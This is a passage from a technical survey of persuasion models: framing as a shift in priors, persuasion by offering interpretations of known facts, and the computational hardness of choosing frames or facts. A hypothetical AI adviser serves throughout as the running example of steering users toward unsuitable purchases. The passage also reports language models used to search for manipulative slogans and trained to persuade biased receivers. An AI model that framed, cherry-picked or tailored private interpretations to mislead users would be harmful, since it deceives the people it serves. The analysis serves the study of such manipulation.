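This separates two kinds of departure from the standard model. If people update by Bayes' rule, the two groups should behave alike at each posterior, since only the posterior matters, but the groups differed at the same posteriors. If people always choose the better action, the share choosing X should jump from 0% to 100% at a posterior of 0.5, but in both groups it rose gradually, in an S-shape.

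Tang and Ho then fitted a model in which some workers guess and the rest mix the correct posterior with a reference belief, as in the rules above. The workers who don't guess choose with some randomness, but make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. On data held back from the fitting, the model's squared error was 0.042 in the first group and 0.051 in the second, compared with 0.123 in both for a model of Bayesian workers and guessers. Part of this improvement comes from dropping the Bayesian model's sharp jump at 0.5, since almost any smooth curve would fit better than the jump. The difference between the two groups is better evidence against Bayes' rule in particular, because neither guessing nor noise in the final choice would produce it.

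The gradual response changes the adviser's best scheme even if users' beliefs are correct. A user at even odds no longer buys for certain, so the adviser can do better by making fewer, more convincing recommendations. In the group with the higher prior, the sender would have done best with a posterior between 0.6 and 0.7, compared with 0.5 in the standard model. If the adviser in the running example aimed for 0.65, it would recommend the product to 46 users in 100. Of those, 16 would be unsuited instead of 30, so unpredictable users, like stubborn ones, get more honest advice.

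The experiment has limits that Tang and Ho mostly acknowledge. Drawing balls from urns is very different from choosing a product, and in every question at least one urn held only red balls. The curves are also averages over many workers, so an S-shape could come from people who each waver near the threshold or from people who each have a sharp but different threshold. The distinction matters for an adviser that can adapt to one person. Because each question involved only one ball, the experiment also didn't test repetition or empty messages, where the theory makes its most striking predictions.

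Researchers already use these rules to simulate receivers. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) instructed language models to play a court that updates by Bayes' rule, by linear underreaction or by Grether's rule, using evidence from historical trials at the Old Bailey in London. Large models could follow the equations from a prompt, but small ones could not. Reinforcement learning cut the small models' errors in belief by 26.5% on parameter values they had not trained on. Small models trained to persuade a variety of such receivers shifted beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than models trained only on Bayesian ones. The advantage held when the receiver was GPT-5-mini, a separate language model, which suggests that what a persuader learns from biased receivers carries over to other receivers.

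## Framing as a shift in the receiver's starting belief

The biased users above make mistakes in weighing evidence. A user who weighs evidence perfectly can still reach the wrong conclusion if their starting belief is wrong, and an adviser may be able to influence that belief. Dütting and colleagues model this influence by adding one move to the standard game.

Before learning the state, the sender picks a frame, such as a slogan, and commits to a signaling scheme. The frame determines the receiver's starting belief through a rule called the *frame-to-belief mapping*. This mapping depends on the receiver and on social norms, so the sender cannot control which belief a given frame produces. The receiver applies Bayes' rule to this starting belief, but the state still comes from the true prior. The rest of the game is standard.

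The running example is a clothing brand with a new product line. The slogan covers the whole line, so shoppers learn nothing from it about any particular jacket. They can learn from discounts, because past seasons have shown them how discounts relate to quality. If the brand varied the slogan by jacket, the slogan would become a signal too, which is why the sender in the model must choose the frame (here, the slogan) first.

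Dütting and colleagues do not explain why a frame has its effect. Users might be responding out of linguistic habit, or inferring something from how brands in general use such words. But a user who knew that this adviser uses the same words for every product would assign them a likelihood ratio of 1 and stay at the true prior. The model therefore describes a user who knows exactly how the adviser picks its recommendations but ignores how it picks its wording.

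### A frame in the adviser example

Suppose the adviser introduces the product as "made for people like you", and this raises the user's prior from 0.3 to 0.4, although the product still suits only 30% of users. The user's prior odds are now 4 to 6, so a "buy" recommendation with a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 brings them to even odds. The adviser can therefore recommend the product to everyone it suits and to two thirds of those it does not. About 77% of users buy (0.3 + 0.7 × 2/3), and the average loss per user is about 0.17 (0.47 − 0.3). A user who hears "buy" believes there is a 50% chance that the product suits them, but the true chance is 39%.

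These figures are close to those for the user with base-rate neglect, who acted as if the product suited about 40% of people. That user's error came from their own bias, whereas here the adviser's wording caused it.

If the frame moves the user's prior to m, where m is at most 0.5, the adviser's best scheme sells to a fraction 0.3 + 0.7 × m/(1 − m) of users. The table compares this with the result when the adviser changes only its wording and keeps the scheme that was best for a prior of 0.3.

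| User's prior after the frame | Sales with the old scheme | Sales with the best new scheme | User's average gain with the new scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 47.5% | 0.125 |
| 0.29 | 0% | 58.6% | 0.014 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 77% | −0.17 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 100% | −0.4 |

In the last row, the new scheme carries no information because the slogan alone is enough to persuade the user. The first row shows that a frame can also help the user. Someone who has just read a skeptical article may start with a belief of 0.2, so the adviser has to offer better evidence than it would to a user with accurate beliefs.

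Tossing a coin between two slogans never beats using the better one, because it earns only the average of the two.

### Persuading someone who starts from a different belief

Once the frame is fixed, the sender faces a receiver whose prior differs from the true one. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, had already solved this problem for two parties who openly disagree. They assume that both sides agree on how likely each message is in each state, and that neither side rules out a state the other considers possible. One side's posterior then follows from the other's, whatever the signaling scheme. With two states, the rule is

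user's odds = correct odds × (user's prior odds / true prior odds).

When the frame raises the user's prior to 0.4, the last factor is (4/6) / (3/7) = 14/9, so the user reaches even odds when the correct odds are 9 to 14, a probability of 39%. With more than two states, the user's posterior is the correct posterior on each state multiplied by the ratio of the user's prior to the true prior, then rescaled so the probabilities add up to 1.

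A frame therefore acts as a distortion function, and the method from the last section applies. The step in the payoff graph moves left from 0.5 to 0.39, and concavification gives sales of 0.3/0.39, or 77%. The distortion function maps straight lines to straight lines, so the adviser again needs only messages that recommend an action. The adviser also gains nothing by sending a long series of messages instead of one, because after reading the frame the user is an ordinary Bayesian with a wrong prior.

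Honest information tends to reduce a frame's effect. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show roughly that when two people have different priors, each expects more informative evidence to bring the other's belief closer to their own prior. In the adviser example, the framed user's average belief is 0.4 if the adviser says nothing more, 0.38 under its best scheme, and 0.3 if it reveals the state. If this user spent in proportion to their belief, the adviser would do best to say nothing after the slogan.

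That advice can fail with three or more states. In Alonso and Câmara's main example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work as hard as possible on a project whose benefit is 1, 1.5 or 2. The bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit they expect. The politician assigns the three values probabilities of 85%, 10% and 5%, while the bureaucrat assigns them 10%, 40% and 50%. The bureaucrat therefore expects a benefit of 1.7, and the politician expects 1.1.

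The politician expects that a pilot study revealing the exact benefit would cut effort to 1.1 on average. Suppose instead that the study reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. Effort falls to 1.5 if it is. Otherwise, the bureaucrat considers a benefit of 2 five times as likely as a benefit of 1, and effort rises to 1.83. The politician thinks this second result is 90% likely, and so expects effort to rise to 1.8 on average.

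Alonso and Câmara prove that the sender gains from some experiment for almost every pair of priors if the receiver's action equals their expectation of the state, the sender's payoff changes smoothly with that action, and there are at least three states. For example, an adviser could use a slogan to make a user hopeful and then truthfully rule out the middling case, which the user would take as good news.

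A receiver's prior can also be wrong for reasons other than framing. Senkov and Kerman (2025), in *Persuasion with simplistic worldviews*, study a receiver who knows how likely each of two features is but ignores the connection between them. The sender can exploit this error but cannot change it. Dütting and colleagues instead let the sender choose the error through framing, and study how hard it is to choose well.

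### Finding the best frame for a fixed scheme

Regulation or a long-term commitment may prevent a company from changing its discounts but leave it free to change its slogan. The second column of the table shows this case for the adviser example. Nobody buys at a prior of 0.29, sales jump to 60% at 0.3, and raising the prior further does not increase them.

Dütting and colleagues illustrate the jump with Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor. The defendant is guilty with probability 0.33, and a frame moves the judge's belief in guilt to 1/3. As printed, the prosecutor always recommends acquittal for the innocent and recommends each verdict half the time for the guilty. A "convict" recommendation would then prove guilt, so the frame would make no difference. The example works if the prosecutor instead always recommends conviction for the guilty and recommends it half the time for the innocent,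 which gives "convict" a likelihood ratio of 2. After that recommendation, a judge who started at 0.33 is just below even odds and acquits, while one who started at 1/3 reaches even odds and convicts. The frame therefore raises the conviction rate from zero to 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.5 = 66.5%.

Dütting and colleagues prove that the sender's payoff is almost certain to jump in this way at some prior if the scheme has a signal that can arrive in every state and the payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. Their proof uses two actions, one better in state 1 and the other in state 2. Because the signal rules out neither state, the receiver's response to it must switch somewhere as the prior moves from certainty of state 1 to certainty of state 2. At that point, a tiny change in the prior changes the sender's payoff by a fixed amount, even though the receiver responds to every other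 signal as before. The argument covers every scheme except very revealing ones, in which every signal rules out at least one state.

Jumps mean that a small mistake can cause a large loss, but the best frame is hard to find because there are many signals. A frame sets a single prior, which has to produce good responses to every signal. A change that persuades the receiver after one signal may lose them after another, so the sender has to decide which signals to give up on.

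Dütting and colleagues make this precise by showing that the framing problem is equivalent to part of a known problem, the *Bayesian Stackelberg game*. In this game, a leader sets the probabilities of its own actions, and a follower of unknown type sees those probabilities and responds. For example, a guard decides how often to patrol each door without knowing what the burglar wants. In the framing problem, the prior corresponds to the patrol probabilities, and each signal corresponds to a type of burglar.

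Conitzer and Sandholm had shown that some of these games are NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method, by encoding the problem of finding a large set of points in a network, no two of which are linked. Dütting and colleagues turn those games into framing problems by adding a state for each signal, with heavy penalties that keep the receiver from considering actions meant for a different signal. So unless every NP problem has a fast solution, no algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best frame in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the accuracy required. This holds even if frames can induce every possible belief and the sender knows exactly which belief each frame induces.

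The result gives users little protection. It concerns the worst case among problems with many states and signals, whereas in the two-state example the adviser can read the answer off a graph. It also concerns a continuous range of beliefs, whereas an adviser who has fifty candidate slogans and knows the starting belief each one produces can calculate the payoff from each.

### Choosing the frame and the scheme together

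The third column of the table has no jumps. When the adviser can adjust its recommendations to the frame, lowering a user's starting belief from 0.3 to 0.29 reduces sales by 1.4 points instead of all 60. Around a prior of 0.4, each extra percentage point of belief adds about two points of sales.

Dütting and colleagues prove that this holds generally, as long as the receiver's prior gives every state some probability. They start from the best scheme for one prior, under which the receiver often only just prefers to follow a recommendation. Each action is clearly best at some belief, and mixing a little of that belief into the posterior after the matching recommendation creates a safety margin. To keep the posteriors averaging to the prior, the new scheme occasionally reveals the state. Every receiver with a nearby prior will follow the new recommendations, and the sender loses little because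 the changes are small.

The margin is essential if the sender might be wrong about the mapping. Suppose the adviser expects its slogan to raise users' starting belief to 0.4 and says "buy" to two thirds of unsuited users, but the slogan raises the belief only to 0.39. Users who are told "buy" then end just short of even odds, and nobody buys. If the adviser had planned for 0.38, it would have sold to 73% of users, about four points less than the 77% it expected. So joint design is robust only if the sender knows roughly how wrong it might be and leaves a large enough margin.

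Computing the best pair is still not easy. Even with two states and three actions, the payoff can fall and then rise higher as the prior changes, so a search that accepts only improvements may settle on the wrong prior. Dütting and colleagues leave open how hard the exact problem is, but they give an approximation method. By a standard result on sampling, if about log(number of actions)/ε² states are drawn from the best prior, their proportions can stand in for that prior, and the receiver loses at most ε by following the recommendations. Some prior made of such coarse fractions must therefore be nearly as good as the best one, so an algorithm can try all of these priors and calculate the best scheme for each.

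The running time is *quasi-polynomial*, meaning it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. The method is still too slow to be practical. With ten states, ten actions and ε = 0.1, it would have to try about six quadrillion priors. The printed proof is complete when frames can induce any belief. When they can induce only some beliefs, the proof has a gap, because it does not show that some frame can induce the coarse prior.

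ε is the limit on the receiver's loss from following a recommendation, weighted by how likely the receiver thought that recommendation was. If a frame makes some states seem almost impossible, the receiver may lose a lot by following a recommendation tied to those states, even though the weighted loss stays below ε. A real user who stopped to think after hearing that recommendation would refuse it.

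When frames can induce any belief and the sender wants the same action in every state, the sender only needs to frame the receiver into a belief at which that action is the receiver's best choice, and can then say nothing informative, as in the last row of the table. A real adviser is limited to the beliefs its wording can produce, and experiments are needed to find out which beliefs those are.

### Searching for slogans with language models

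Dütting and colleagues use language models to estimate the mapping and to search for frames. Their main test case is a clothing brand, modeled on Patagonia and known for rugged mountain gear, that wants to sell to fashion-conscious mall shoppers. Each product is either chic or functional, and either durable or not. A shopper can buy at full price, buy on sale or not buy.

The researchers gave GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 a description of the shoppers, Patagonia's real slogan ("Build the best product"), and the text for one of its jackets. Each model estimated ten times the probability that such a shopper would assign to each of the four product types. For comparison, 55 people recruited online saw the same material and judged, for each pair of types, which one the shopper would consider more likely. A statistical model converted these judgments into probabilities. GPT-5.2's estimates were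 very close to the human ones. Claude's differed more but ranked the four types in the same order. The brand's calculated profit was similar under all three sets of beliefs.

GPT-5.2 then stood in for the shopper while each model in turn wrote slogans and product descriptions. After every attempt, a solver calculated the best discount scheme for the estimated belief, a language model scored the text for factual accuracy, and the writer received the results as feedback. Both writers improved on Patagonia's text for this audience. Claude made bolder changes between rounds and did better, with the slogan "City Sharp. Mountain Ready." GPT-5.2 settled on "Where style meets substance."

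A language model predicted these gains, and nobody tested the new slogans on people. The 55 participants judged only the original Patagonia text. The search also depends on predicting how beliefs change from one frame to another, which is harder than estimating beliefs under one frame.

An earlier version of the study did compare frames, using GPT-4o and descriptions of a real-estate agent. For one home buyer, the best description mentioned school districts and that the agent was a fellow dog owner. It raised the agent's calculated payoff from 0.33 to 0.42, where the maximum was 0.46. When 50 people rated the original and improved descriptions, their beliefs moved in the same direction as the model's, but by less. An adviser that relied on the model's estimate would therefore set its standard of evidence too low. For example, if it planned for a prior of 0.4 and users reached only 0.35, it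 would sell nothing. Participants in both studies were guessing what a described customer would think, so the data provide little evidence about how a slogan changes a reader's own beliefs.

The clothing study shows that such a search can reward misleading shoppers. The paper says the brand's ideal is for shoppers to believe the products are "functional and durable", but this is probably a slip for "chic and durable", since in its payoff tables these shoppers lose 50 by paying full price for durable functional wear. The brand's assumed prior, which came from a language model, is that 65% of the products are functional. If a frame convinced shoppers that everything was chic and they all paid full price, the brand would earn its maximum of 6.8 per item, and shoppers would lose about 33. The accuracy check catches false statements, but it would not prevent this false impression because its instructions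 allow omissions and words like "stylish".

### Do frames change beliefs?

All of this assumes that a frame changes what the receiver believes. It might instead change what they want, as the wording of the disease problem seems to. Sales figures cannot distinguish these possibilities, because a frame that lifts the user's prior to 0.4 and a frame that makes them willing to buy at a 39% chance lead to the same purchases under every signaling scheme. Researchers would have to ask people what they believe, or find a situation where only one of the two explanations predicts an effect.

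Dütting and colleagues rely mainly on an experiment of the second kind. In *Social framing effects*, Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012) had people play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. People cooperated more when the game was called the "Community Game" than when it was called the "Stock Market Game". The difference vanished when only one player chose their own action, although the name "Community" should still have had an effect there if it made people want to cooperate. It also vanished when the players moved one after the other. Ellingsen and colleagues conclude that the name changes what players expect of each other. Many people will cooperate if they think the other player will, and a shared label helps them guess what the other player will do.

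Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz (2020), in *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game*, found the same pattern and also measured beliefs. In one version of their prisoner's dilemma, players decided how much of their own money to give to the other player, and in the other version, how much of the other player's money to take. The possible payoffs were identical. Among 106 players, cooperation was more than twice as high in the giving version, and players expected more cooperation from each other. In a dictator game, where one person divides money and the other can only accept, the wording made no significant difference to the choices of 96 dictators.

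The beliefs in that experiment are weaker evidence than they look, because players reported them after choosing, and people who cooperate may assume that others are like them. Goerg and colleagues also cite a study by Capraro and Vanzo in which loaded words changed choices in a dictator game. People were more generous when the selfish option was described as stealing than when the generous one was described as donating. Strong enough wording can therefore change choices even when there is no other player's move to predict.

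*Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) later reported a repeated game in which people contributed more under the name "Wall Street" than under "Community", the reverse of the usual result. The difference disappeared after controlling for players' beliefs, which supports the belief explanation. But the reversal means that the same label can shift beliefs in opposite directions in different games, so an adviser can't predict a frame's effect from the words alone. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* reports mixed effects of framing in public goods games, in which players decide how much to pay into a common pot. Both preferences and beliefs predicted how much people cooperated.

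These games also differ from the adviser's slogan. They involve beliefs about what another player will do, and a label can change those beliefs partly because both players see it and know that the other sees it too. A belief about whether a product suits you does not depend on this shared knowledge. Dütting and colleagues cite work by Nelson and Oxley that found framing effects on beliefs in persuasion problems, which are closer to the adviser's case. Even in that case, the model also requires people to treat the new belief as their prior and then update it correctly, and the label experiments were not designed to test this updating.

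## Persuading by offering an interpretation of known facts

In model persuasion, the user already has the evidence and the adviser only explains what it means, whereas a frame works before the user sees any evidence. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) gives two examples in which the persuader adds no facts: an estate agent says that local prices are high because of the schools, and a presidential candidate who does badly in Iowa tells donors that Iowa doesn't predict the nomination.

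An interpretation is a likelihood function, which gives the probability of the observed facts in each state. The receiver starts with a default interpretation. The sender sees the facts and proposes another. The receiver then compares how well the two explain the facts, using

fit = sum over states of (prior on the state × probability of the facts in that state).

If the proposed interpretation fits the known facts at least as well as the default one, the receiver adopts it, updates by Bayes' rule and acts. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that receivers can judge interpretations but can't invent them, and that they have no view in advance about which interpretations are plausible. Their receivers also overlook that the sender chose the interpretation after seeing the facts.

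### The entrepreneur example

An investor is deciding whether to back an entrepreneur's sixth startup. The first two failed and the next three succeeded. The investor initially considers every success rate θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. Suppose that one success rate really does govern all the startups, and that this is also the investor's default. After s successes in n attempts, the predicted chance of another success is (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is 4/7 here, or 57%. The fit is

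∫ (1 − θ)² θ³ dθ = 1/60, or 1.7%,

where the integral runs from 0 to 1.

The entrepreneur says that everything changed after the second failure, so only the last three startups count. The prediction rises to (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80%. Because the early and late startups now have separate success rates, the fit is

∫ (1 − θ)² dθ × ∫ θ³ dθ = 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, or 8.3%.

The investor adopts the false interpretation because it fits the facts five times better than the true one. The true interpretation has to explain both streaks with a single success rate, and any rate that makes three successes likely makes two failures unlikely. The same formulas give the results for the other points at which the entrepreneur could claim the rate changed.

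| Startups that count | Predicted chance of success | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| All five (the truth) | 57% | 1.7% |
| Last four | 67% | 2.5% |
| Last three | 80% | 8.3% |
| Last two | 75% | 2.8% |
| Last one | 67% | 1.7% |

This test can favor the simpler story. After two failures in a row, a single success rate has a fit of 1/3, while two separate rates have a fit of 1/4. The entrepreneur's advantage comes from choosing where to place the break after seeing the results. An investor who had given a break a 10% chance beforehand, spread evenly over the four possible places, would predict 61%. Most of the jump to 80% comes from ignoring how likely a break was beforehand.

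Schwartzstein and Sunderam find the same pattern in the business book *Good to Great*, which picked 11 companies with 15 years of exceptional stock returns and explained what had made them great. By their calculation, the story that these companies had changed fit the returns 8 times better than a constant average return did. Over the nearly 20 years that followed, the companies did slightly worse than the market. When those years are included, the story fits 25% worse than the constant average. The book was still a bestseller in 2017.

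### The trade-off between fit and movement

The sender can't make the receiver believe just anything, because an interpretation that moves beliefs a long way fits badly. Under any interpretation, Bayes' rule gives

posterior on a state = prior on the state × probability of the facts in that state / fit.

The probability in the middle is at most 1, so the fit is at most the prior divided by the posterior. This holds for every state, and the state whose probability rises by the largest factor sets the tightest limit. If that factor is 2, no interpretation can have a fit above 1/2. Facts that fit an interpretation well are unsurprising under it, and unsurprising facts are no reason to change one's mind. Since the proposal must also match the default, the sender can induce a belief only if, in every state,

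posterior ≤ prior / fit of the default.

If the receiver will consider any likelihood function at all, the sender can induce every belief that meets this condition.

In the adviser example, suppose the user has read one review and reviews are right three quarters of the time. The probability of a positive review is then 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.4, and that of a negative one is 0.6. A user who interprets a negative review correctly puts the chance that the product suits them at 12.5%. The adviser replies that products that suit people like them always get a negative review at first, while only 3/7 of unsuitable products do. The fit of this interpretation is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, which matches the default, and the user's belief that the product suits them rises to 0.5 and they buy it.

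The likelihoods of 1 and 3/7 are the same as in the adviser's best signaling scheme in the standard game. In that game the likelihoods were true, so the adviser could say "buy" to only 60% of users. Here the adviser can claim them to every user who saw a negative review. Users who saw a positive review buy without help, so everybody buys. But if the adviser claimed that a negative review proves the product suitable, the fit would be only 0.3, which is too low for the user to accept the story.

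Schwartzstein and Sunderam call a receiver who will consider any interpretation "maximally open to persuasion", and they accept that this is unrealistic. Such an investor could be persuaded to predict a 99% chance of success for the entrepreneur. The investor would accept the story that the best sixtieth of entrepreneurs always fail twice and then succeed three times, and that nobody else does. This story fits the known facts exactly as well as the truth does, and the average success rate in that top sixtieth is 99%. An investor who will consider only claims about which startups count would predict at most 80%.

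The trade-off also requires that the sender can't change the receiver's prior. Schwartzstein and Sunderam, in *Online Appendix*, show that a sender who can propose both a prior and an interpretation can induce any belief in a maximally open receiver. The sender asserts the desired belief as the prior and adds that the facts were inevitable, which fits the facts perfectly. An adviser that can both frame and interpret, as a chatbot can, may therefore face much weaker limits than either model suggests.

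An interpretation can't raise the probability of a state that the receiver has ruled out, because Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior probability, which is zero. Galperti (2019), in *Persuasion*, studies senders who want to change the receiver's worldview, meaning the set of states the receiver considers possible. This can require evidence that the receiver had thought impossible, and the standard Bayesian framework can't represent the change because Bayes' rule is undefined after an event with probability zero. Galperti finds when changing the worldview is the sender's best choice, and when the sender does better to hide the disconfirming evidence and exploit the existing one.

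### How an interpretation can help and harm

Schwartzstein and Sunderam divide the effect of persuasion on the receiver into two parts. The *information component* is what the receiver would gain, on average, by switching from the default interpretation to the true one. The *framing component* is the further change from acting on the sender's interpretation instead of the true one. The information component can't be negative and the framing component can't be positive, because nobody does better on average by acting on a wrong interpretation than on the true one.

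Without an interpretation, users who can't make sense of reviews ignore them, never buy and gain nothing. With the true interpretation, they would buy after a positive review. Then 22.5% of users would buy a suitable product and 17.5% an unsuitable one, so the information component is 0.225 − 0.175 = 0.05. Under the adviser's interpretation everyone buys, and the average gain is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The framing component is therefore −0.4 − 0.05 = −0.45.

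The total can also be positive. A patient who can't read a test result may be better off with a doctor's slightly slanted explanation than with none. But if the receiver already interprets the facts correctly, the information component is zero and only the harm remains. Kamenica and Gentzkow's guarantee that the receiver never does worse than if they ignored the sender therefore fails here, even though the sender hasn't hidden or invented any facts.

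### Why more data can help the persuader

Suppose the user reads ten independent reviews instead of one. A user who interpreted the reviews correctly could now usually tell whether the product suits them. But no sequence of ten reviews has a probability above 4%, so the adviser's story never needs to fit the reviews much better than that. Dividing the prior of 0.3 by a fit of at most 0.04 gives at least 7.5, which is above 1, so the limit no longer binds. The adviser can make a maximally open user certain that the product suits them, regardless of what the reviews contain.

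Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that with enough data that are open to interpretation, the sender can induce any belief that the other data don't rule out. Data with only one possible reading eventually lead the receiver to the truth. They also simulate a less open receiver, who watches a series of coin flips and accepts only stories of the form "the last K flips count". The receiver's average error still grows with the length of the series, because a longer series contains more stretches that favor the sender. It would not grow if the number of available stories stayed fixed.

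A sender who can choose which data to collect may therefore prefer uninformative data. Suppose the user spends in proportion to their belief, and the adviser runs a test with three equally likely results that have nothing to do with suitability. Each result has a fit of 1/3 under the truth, so the adviser can raise the user's belief to 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 whatever the result. In the standard game, no signaling scheme could raise this user's average spending.

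These results depend heavily on what counts as data. Adding an irrelevant detail, such as the order of the reviews, makes the default interpretation fit less well, while a story in which everything was inevitable fits as well as before. The theory therefore needs some account of which details a person wants explained, which Schwartzstein and Sunderam leave to the modeler's judgment.

Irrelevant details do seem to influence people. Pin and colleagues (2026) gave people true details that, by Bayes' rule, should not have changed their beliefs about which of two states was real. Some people responded as if the two states were equally likely, more often when the details were clues in a story than in an abstract problem about urns. This looks more like forgetting the base rate than searching for a better fit. A user who reacted this way would raise their belief from 0.3 to 0.5 and buy.

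### Private messages

An interpretation that persuades one person can fail with another. Schwartzstein and Sunderam imagine a broker who wants two investors, Pat and Oscar, to buy a fund that had high returns last year. Each invests if he thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the fund is good. Pat's prior is 20%, and he believes that last year's returns correctly indicate a fund's quality 75% of the time. His beliefs give the high returns a probability of 35%, which is called their fit, and raise his estimate that the fund is good to 43%. Oscar's prior is 40%. He thinks returns are unrelated to quality and that 64% of all funds had high returns, so his estimate stays at 40%.

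The broker can persuade both if she speaks to each in private. She tells Oscar that good funds always have high returns and that 40% of bad funds do too. The fit is 64%, which matches his default, and his belief rises to 62.5%. She tells Pat that only 20% of bad funds have high returns. The fit is 36%, just above his default, and his belief rises to 56%.

No public message persuades both Pat and Oscar. Pat accepts Oscar's version, which fits even better for him, but it leaves his belief at 38%, too low to persuade him to invest. Oscar rejects Pat's version because its fit is only 52% for him. Announcing both versions doesn't help, since Pat then picks the one meant for Oscar. A public message can also backfire. If Pat's prior were 25%, he would invest on his own, but hearing Oscar's version would dissuade him.

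Schwartzstein and Sunderam conclude that a sender gains from tailored, private messages when the audience is diverse. An AI adviser talks to each user separately, so it can give each one a different interpretation of the same facts without anyone noticing.

### Competing interpretations

Suppose a competitor also talks to the user and wants to stop them from buying. It can say that every product gets reviews like these, whether it suits the user or not. If that story is true, the reviews were certain to appear, so its fit is 1 and no other story can fit better. It also leaves the user's belief at the prior of 0.3, so they don't buy. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that when a receiver is maximally open and two senders want to move beliefs in opposite directions, the only equilibrium belief is the prior. In the entrepreneur example, the investor's belief would go back to 50%.

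Competition therefore protects the user from the adviser's story but also keeps the user from learning anything from the reviews. In a trial, competition can bring out the whole truth when rival lawyers choose what evidence to gather, but when they choose how to explain ambiguous evidence, the jury decides as it would have without that evidence. Proposals to have AIs debate in front of a human judge could run into the same problem. Competition has a weaker effect when receivers consider fewer interpretations, and in the simulations it pulled beliefs only part of the way back to the prior. The order of arguments can also matter. If the prosecutor speaks first and the jury absorbs the argument before hearing the defense, the defense may be unable to undo it.

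An honest interpreter is at a disadvantage because the truth often fits the known facts badly. Against a rival who simply states the truth, the entrepreneur can induce a prediction of 99%. If the rival instead leads people to the correct prediction of 57% with a false story that fits 29 times better than the truth, the entrepreneur can raise the prediction to at most 76%. A scientist who insists that some of the variation is just noise gives up the advantage of a better fit.

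### Interpretations offered before the facts are known

An adviser may not know which reviews a user has read. In *Tailored Stories*, Aina (2024) studies a sender who must supply interpretations before knowing what the receiver will see, but can supply several. The receiver later adopts whichever one best fits what they see.

In her main example, a politician wants voters to see him as the legitimate president whatever the reported result. Before the election, voters hear that the count is almost always right. They also hear that the election is rigged, so that if he really wins he will almost certainly be reported as the loser. A voter who gives him a 70% chance of winning fairly adopts the first story if he is declared the winner and the second if he isn't. The voter's belief that he is the legitimate winner rises to over 99% if he is declared the winner and to 82% if he is declared the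 loser. No single interpretation could produce both increases, because under Bayes plausibility beliefs can't rise after every possible result.

The same two stories have the opposite effect on a voter who starts at 30%. This voter thinks the election was rigged if the candidate is declared the winner and fair if he isn't, and so never accepts him. The stories push voters with priors above one third and those with priors below it apart, whatever the result. Aina offers the 2020 US election as suggestive evidence. The gap between Democrats and Republicans in confidence that their own vote would be counted accurately grew from 10.9 to 51.7 points once the result was known. Supporters of a losing candidate usually lose some confidence, but the gap was much wider than in earlier elections.

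Aina also proves exactly which beliefs the sender can induce. For each possible piece of news, there is a best fit among the interpretations that lead to the desired belief. The sender can succeed if and only if these best fits add up to at least 1. Suppose one review is still to come, and an adviser wants the user to hold a belief of 0.5 whether it is positive or negative. The best fits are 0.6 and 0.6, which add up to 1.2, so the adviser can succeed by offering one interpretation in which positive reviews are a sign of suitability and another in which negative reviews are. It can't make the user certain in both cases, because the best fits are then 0.3 and 0.3, which add up to only 0.6. If the user starts at 50%, however, the adviser can make them believe anything.

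Users can do worse by insisting on a consistent story. *The perils of a coherent narrative* (Ispano, 2023) considers a receiver who knows how often each kind of news occurs and accepts only interpretations that keep those frequencies right. If the adviser has to give one interpretation in advance, it can't make both reviews good news, so it picks the more common one. It says that a negative review is a good sign, which makes a positive review proof that the product is unsuitable. Users then buy only after negative reviews, and they lose 0.45 on average. If the adviser could wait and explain each review as it came, everyone would buy and the average loss would be 0.4. The demand for consistency hurts users here because it turns a truly positive review into bad news. If reviews were right less than 70% of the time, a positive one would not justify buying anyway, and the demand would never hurt.

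The table shows what happens in each case when the user sees a single review that is right 75% of the time.

| Who interprets the review | Share who buy | User's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, and the user ignores it | 0% | 0 |
| The user, correctly | 40% | 0.05 |
| The adviser, after seeing it | 100% | −0.4 |
| The adviser, in advance, with two stories | 100% | −0.4 |
| The adviser, in advance, with one consistent story | 60% | −0.45 |
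| The adviser and a rival with the opposite aim | 0% | 0 |

### How hard it is to find persuasive facts

Senders also influence people by choosing which facts to mention. In *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, Wojtowicz (2024) studies how much computation this takes. The problem is to decide, given a list of facts, a claim and a target level of belief, whether some selection of the facts raises the listener's belief in the claim to the target. He states that this problem is NP-complete, so anyone can quickly check a proposed selection, but nobody knows a fast general method of finding one. The problem is difficult because each fact can change what the others imply.

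The printed proof doesn't establish this. It is meant to encode the problem of covering a set with pieces that don't overlap, but its construction allows overlaps, so revealing every fact is always a best answer. The result can instead be proved using the set-cover problem, a standard NP-complete problem. Suppose each fact rules out some alternatives to the claim, but also some of the ways the claim could be true. The sender then has to rule out the alternatives using as few facts as possible, which is the set-cover problem.

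Wojtowicz uses the result to explain why people accept other people's arguments even when all the facts are public, and why law and advertising employ so many skilled people. An AI with more computing power can search more selections of facts than a person can, but each additional fact doubles the number of selections. A machine that is a million times faster can therefore handle only about 20 more facts by brute force.

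As with the search for the best frame, this result protects users only weakly, because it concerns the worst case. Wojtowicz notes that cherry-picking is often easy, for instance when each fact counts for or against the claim independently of the others. He also describes choosing facts and choosing an interpretation as equivalent problems, but for Schwartzstein and Sunderam's maximally open receiver, a one-line formula gives the best interpretation. A user who checks an argument can see that the selected facts support the claim, but can't see what the adviser left out.

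### Distrusting the interpreter

Schwartzstein and Sunderam extend their model to address the objection that people should be wary of an explanation from someone who stands to gain from it. A skeptical receiver multiplies the fit of any self-serving interpretation by 1 − σ, where σ measures the degree of skepticism, and the highest belief the sender can induce shrinks by the same factor.

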